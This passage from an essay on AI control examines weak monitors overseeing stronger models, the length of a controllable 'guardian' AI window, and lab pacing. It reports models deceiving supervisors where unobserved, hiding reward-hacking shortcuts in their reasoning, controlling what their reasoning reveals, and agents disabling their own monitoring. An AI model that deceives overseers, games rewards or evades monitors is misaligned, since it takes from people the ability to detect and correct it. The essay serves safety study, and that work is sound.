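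*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which weak language models could judge strong ones under some conditions, but failed when the gap in ability became too large. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) cites experiments in which strong models appeared to do what their weak supervisors expected, but misbehaved where the supervisors couldn't see. This deception increased with the gap in ability.

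But a monitor can fail for reasons other than weakness. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine AI monitors on a task where a 20-line program could get the best possible score. The monitors fell 39.1 points short of that score on average, and the more capable ones were not detectably better, though a sample of nine would reveal only a large difference. When the researchers told seven of the monitors what to compare, the average accuracy of those seven rose from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. This is encouraging for a guardian's makers, because they can write better instructions much sooner than they can build a better monitor they trust. Better instructions help only if the makers know what to look for, though, and Yudkowsky worries about options that nobody has thought of.

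Human reviewers also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how this affects a guard that refers an AI agent's suspicious actions to a person. If the guard refers too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through, and if it refers too many, the tired reviewer approves them without really looking. In the model, more human review makes the system less safe past a certain point. This result follows from the paper's assumption about fatigue, not from an experiment with people, but it is plausible because clicking through a long series of warnings is a familiar experience. A guardian that watched thousands of data centers could easily produce more alerts than its overseers could read.

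*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading company putting methods for supervising stronger AIs into production. It also identifies no research on how human oversight could keep up with the huge amount of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

### Reading what an AI writes to itself

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which helps a weaker overseer follow a stronger AI. An overseer who could never work out alone why a piece of code is harmful may be able to read in that reasoning that the AI intends harm. Google found that a developer can accidentally make the reasoning less useful as evidence.

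Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon gives figures for the small training run in which the company accidentally penalized a model for writing about its shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a good score without properly doing the task. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model left 11.2 percent of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of training and 36.4 percent at the end. Words connected with such cheating became 61 percent rarer, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have wrongly concluded that it was cheating less.

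In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. No production model came from the penalized run, and Dragan and Popa present it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Still, nobody at Google intended the penalty to have this effect. A guardian's makers would be under strong pressure to train away any sign of disloyalty, and they might teach it to hide its disloyalty instead.

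Written reasoning can also mislead without such a penalty. Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, describes models that were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and answered yes to both with a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was as high as 13 percent in one production model and 0.04 percent in the best one. Reasoning is useful evidence, but it does not fully explain how a model reached its answer. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. An overseer who also sees what the AI does is better able to catch the problem, at least when the actions are simple enough to understand.

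A model might also learn to choose what its reasoning reveals. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. A developer can therefore rely on an AI's written reasoning for months before discovering that the AI was able to hide its thoughts.

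### From today's monitors to stronger AIs

In October 2026, Rein and Kaufman reported that a three-week exercise had found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). They wrote the report for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The same month, OpenAI also described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

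These failures don't show that OpenAI's agents had reached the control limit. That limit depends on what good countermeasures could prevent, and a company may be using much worse ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the oversight an organization can carry out from the oversight it achieves, which may be less because of cost or negligence. Rein and Kaufman examined the system as it stood in July, and people can repair flaws once they know about them. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not evaluated the fixes.

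The two cases also don't show that the agents were scheming. OpenAI suggests that they may have been "benign" and merely too persistent in finishing their tasks, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The motive matters less to a guardian's makers than one might expect, because they lose the information a monitor would have given them whether an agent switches it off on purpose or because it misread an instruction. An agent that misread an instruction is less likely to exploit the opportunity, though.

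If a weak AI can get past a monitor, a stronger one almost certainly can too, but a monitor that holds against a weak AI may still fail against a stronger one, or against the same AI once it has a reason to try. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports METR's standard that monitoring must "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks". A long record without incidents doesn't show that a monitor meets that standard, because the AIs it watched may never have attacked.

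Exercises like METR's come closer, because human experts play the part of a hostile AI. If capable people with inside knowledge and several weeks can't get past the controls, an AI of similar skill would probably struggle too. But no human can play an AI far more capable than the testers. For such an AI, developers have to extrapolate from contests like those of Engels and colleagues, in which both sides are weaker than that AI and the gap between them stands in for the gap between people and the AI. A guardian's makers could therefore test directly whether they can control an AI of about human ability, but how confident they could be of controlling a much stronger one would depend on how far the trend in those contests continues.

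## How long the window would stay open

Even if an AI can be strong enough to stop rivals and still be controllable, its developer needs time to use it. Developers keep making their AIs more capable, so they may pass through the window in a few months. A developer could stay inside it by holding its AI's capability steady, but then its rivals would catch up, and one of them might build a dangerous AI before the developer's own AI had stopped them.

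### The head starts people have assumed

In a September 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky described a best case in which people had already overcome many of the social difficulties. In that case, he expected a period of three months to two years when only a very few developers would have an AGI that they could scale up until it destroyed the world. Those developers would have to avoid scaling it up that far and also use it to keep the world safe once many others had the same code.

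Greenblatt and Shlegeris were somewhat more hopeful in Redwood Research's 2024 essay. They thought a small group of leaders would likely have transformatively useful AI one to three years before other developers created a large risk. If the leaders kept their own AIs under control, that might be long enough.

Part of the difference may come from where each estimate starts. Greenblatt and Shlegeris count from the first AI that is very useful for safety, which could arrive well before the AGI Yudkowsky had in mind. But both estimates describe the lead of a group. A single American company can't rely on having years, because its American competitors are only a few months behind. If these companies were all careful, the lead that mattered would be their lead over everyone else.

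### How far behind the followers are now

Estimates of how far China trails the American leaders range from four months to a year. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports Mozilla's figure of four months, which covers models that anyone can download. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the gap at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and mentioned export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). All these figures fall within Yudkowsky's range, but only Amodei's upper figure of twelve months reaches the low end of Greenblatt and Shlegeris's.

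The gap also depends on the skill. In July, British and American government institutes tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model. It scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The tests included turning a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). We can't convert these scores into months without knowing when American models scored 32 percent, but they suggest that a follower can be close in general ability and still far behind in a skill that matters for sabotage.

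In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a lead measured while everyone is racing may be a poor guide to what would happen if the leaders slowed down. They divide the ability of Chinese models into a part that China produces with its own chips, researchers and data, and a part it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. Suppose Chinese developers are nine months behind and would advance half as fast if they had nothing American to copy. If the Americans stopped and also cut off the copying, the Chinese would need eighteen months to catch up. But if a rival stole the leading model, the lead would disappear immediately.

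### Fifteen months of safety work

Greenblatt and Shlegeris offer a calculation of how much time a careful developer might need. Suppose people take three months to set up the control measures and other safeguards. Suppose also that the research still to be done, enough to make all earlier human work obsolete, would take thirty years without AI, and that the controlled AI speeds it up thirtyfold. The total is

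3 months + (30 years ÷ 30) = 15 months.

An AI that sped up research 3,000 times would finish the thirty years of work in under four days, but people would still need three months to prepare. Making the AI's research a hundred times faster therefore makes the whole job only about five times faster. Greenblatt and Shlegeris conclude that a developer has limited reason to use a stronger AI, which might also be much more dangerous. They are applying Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole job.

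The same calculation can show how much speedup a developer would need to meet a deadline. A developer with twelve months would have nine left after the preparations, and would need an AI that sped up research 40 times. With six months it would need a speedup of 120 times, and with three months or less no AI would be fast enough. So a short lead pushes a developer toward stronger AIs, which are more likely to be above the control limit.

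Fifteen months may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that AI can speed up all of the research equally. If a tenth of the thirty years consisted of waiting for experiments that AI could not speed up, the total would be a little over four years. The three months of preparation might be easier to reduce. Greenblatt and Shlegeris recommended that companies practice controlling their existing models as if the models could already scheme, and a company that had done so would have less to set up later.

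They didn't assume that anybody would have fifteen months. They thought that if developers advanced as fast as possible, the time between the first useful, controllable AI and the first uncontrollable one was reasonably likely to be too short, perhaps six months or a year. They considered it plausible that people could hold off for several years. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a more alarming forecast from Christiano, who now sees a potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

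By this rough calculation, a guardian's makers would need a lead of at least three months to prepare it, and the guardian would then have to hold rivals back for another year while people used controlled AIs to do the research.

### A simple model of the window's length

A toy model makes it easier to see what the length of the window depends on. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that ability is some quantity that can double, such as the factor by which an AI speeds up research, and that a developer's best AI doubles in ability every T months. (Doubling has no clear meaning on the earlier scale of 0 to 100.) If the control limit is r times the enforcement threshold, the window lasts

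T × log₂(r) months,

because log₂(r) is the number of doublings between the two marks. With a doubling time of three months and a control limit eight times the enforcement threshold, the AI passes through the window in three doublings, or nine months. For the window to last fifteen months, the control limit would have to be 32 times the enforcement threshold. If ability doubled every six months instead, a factor of about 5.7 would be enough.

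Slower progress lengthens the window more than better countermeasures do, at least when the window is already fairly wide. In the nine-month example, doubling the control limit allows one more doubling of ability, which adds three months, while halving the pace of progress adds nine months.

The model's assumption of a constant doubling time may overstate how long the window lasts, since more capable AIs can speed up the work of improving AIs. Suppose that the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the last. The same window then lasts a little over seven months. Under this assumption, no window could last fifteen months, however high the control limit, because even an endless series of such doublings would take only fifteen months in total.

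The leader also has to finish its guardian before a rival builds a dangerous AI. Suppose a rival is nine months behind, ability doubles every three months, and stopping rivals takes twice the ability at which an AI becomes dangerous. The leader would then finish its guardian three months after passing the danger threshold, six months before the rival passed it. If stopping rivals took eight times the dangerous level of ability, the leader would finish on the day the rival passed the threshold.

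### What has been doubling every three months

Nobody has measured how fast AIs are gaining the abilities a guardian would need. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures a related skill, experimental research taste. On eight tasks typical of research at leading AI companies, a model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours of computing. At least two of 24 human experts also attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt was used as the standard.

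They then compared how much computing each model and the expert needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours where the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of two. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3.

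Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of how much computing a model had used. On this measure, the models' results relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. The models had become much faster at matching an expert, but how far they could surpass one had not increased as sharply.

The choice of measure makes an enormous difference to the toy model, as the table shows.

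| Doubling time | Length of the window if the control limit is 8 times the enforcement threshold | Factor needed for 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months (fast end of the interval) | 5 months | about 450 |
| 3.0 months (computing needed) | 9 months | 32 |
| 5.0 months (slow end of the interval) | 15 months | 8 |
| 14.6 months (final score) | 44 months | about 2 |

The three-month figure also rests on less than a year of data and on tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn chose for their quick feedback and easily checked results. They warn that other tasks or a different computing budget could change the doubling time. When they put their faster trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a substitution they call naive, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

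None of the tasks measures hacking or escape from a guarded computer. How long a saboteur AI's window stays open depends on how fast those skills improve, and they could improve faster or slower than research taste. The table gives a guardian's makers a reason to plan for a short window, but it is not evidence that the window will be short.

### Using restraint inside the window

Carlsmith worries that developers will pass through the sweet spot too fast for it to matter. He thinks this depends on how wide the sweet spot is, how fast AI advances by default, and how much people can slow down if they try. The first two correspond to r and T in the toy model, and slowing down increases T.

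If AI development can be slowed or paused for only a limited time, he would save that time for this period, when AIs can do much more with it. If an AI speeds up research thirtyfold, a one-month pause allows as much research as two and a half years at the ordinary pace.

Carlsmith acknowledges problems with stopping there. The AIs are already close to being able to disempower humanity, and anyone who used them to develop stronger AIs could make progress very quickly. A developer that holds its AI's ability steady also stops getting better help from it. People may also struggle to tell that they are in the sweet spot. Greenblatt and Shlegeris are more optimistic about this, because they think tests of control give developers a somewhat clearer line to stop at than other standards would.

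Carlsmith also fears that AIs will learn to automate the development of stronger AIs well before they are much use for safety. T would then shrink before the useful part of the window began. Rogero also expects the leading laboratories to go straight past any such range. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by company employees, describes the pressure on each company not to slow down alone, which is a reason to expect this.

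### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's recent delay is a small test of whether a leading company will slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies had to slow down so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to work that included alignment.

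So a leading company slowed part of its work with competitors close behind, and Amodei says no incident forced it to. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of Rogero's prediction. But Lifland's median estimate of the effect is two to three days, and three more days would lengthen a nine-month window by only about 1 percent. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It also describes the pause in pretraining, so it may leave out the effect of moving so many employees.

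Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Lifland's estimate is about right, most of the research continued during the delay, so Anthropic lost little of its lead and the world gained little time. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't easily rule out.

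A waiting period looks more effective. A company may not use a new model for its own AI research until a set time after finishing it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the industry. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if a company kept to it as AI took over more of the research, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

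In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and the shorter wait by 37. The delay is longer than the wait because the rule slows each new generation of models, but not much longer, because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two, but Gould and Bostock don't think his proposals would.

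These estimates all come from one group's model of how AI will speed up its own development, so an error in that model could affect all of them. But even the most favorable estimate is about five months, a third as long as the period in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's calculation.

### How a guardian could lengthen its own window

Competition is the main reason a developer can't stop advancing its AI inside the window. A guardian that slowed the rivals would remove some of that pressure, and its makers could advance more slowly without losing their lead. If it stopped the rivals completely, its makers could hold its ability steady for as long as the stop lasted. Treaties and chip controls would help in the same way.

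If the guardian in the nine-month example halved its rivals' pace, and its makers halved their own to match, the doubling time would rise from three months to six. The window would then last eighteen months if this happened on the day it opened, fifteen if the makers first spent three months on preparations, and twelve if the guardian took effect only after six months. A guardian that took nine months to take effect would gain no time, because by then its makers would have had to choose between letting a rival overtake them and building an AI they couldn't control.

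People could use the time gained to improve the countermeasures, which would extend the window further. In the slower world, each doubling of the control limit would add six months instead of three. If people could double the limit at least as fast as ability doubled, the window would never close. A guardian that slows rivals only a little might therefore still be valuable if it starts early.

Arriving late loses months and also raises the enforcement threshold, because rivals grow stronger and more numerous. Once a rival has a dangerous AI, slowing its next training run doesn't remove the one it already has. Yudkowsky based his 2021 deadline on the same concern. He thought the first developers had to act before too many others could turn up the intelligence of their own AIs.

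Some early steps don't require a guardian to attack anyone. Cutting off distillation would slow followers that depend on it, and protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, would keep a thief from erasing the lead. Better security for the weights was one of Amodei's two main reasons for the six-week delay. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would go further and have American companies advance as slowly as they could without losing, while pursuing various ways to slow China down.

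A guardian that has to do more than this can gain the most time when it is newest, which is also when its makers have had the least opportunity to test it. Each further month of testing makes the guardian less likely to betray them, but the rivals advance at full speed during that month. In the example, extending the preparations from three months to six would shorten the window from fifteen months to twelve.
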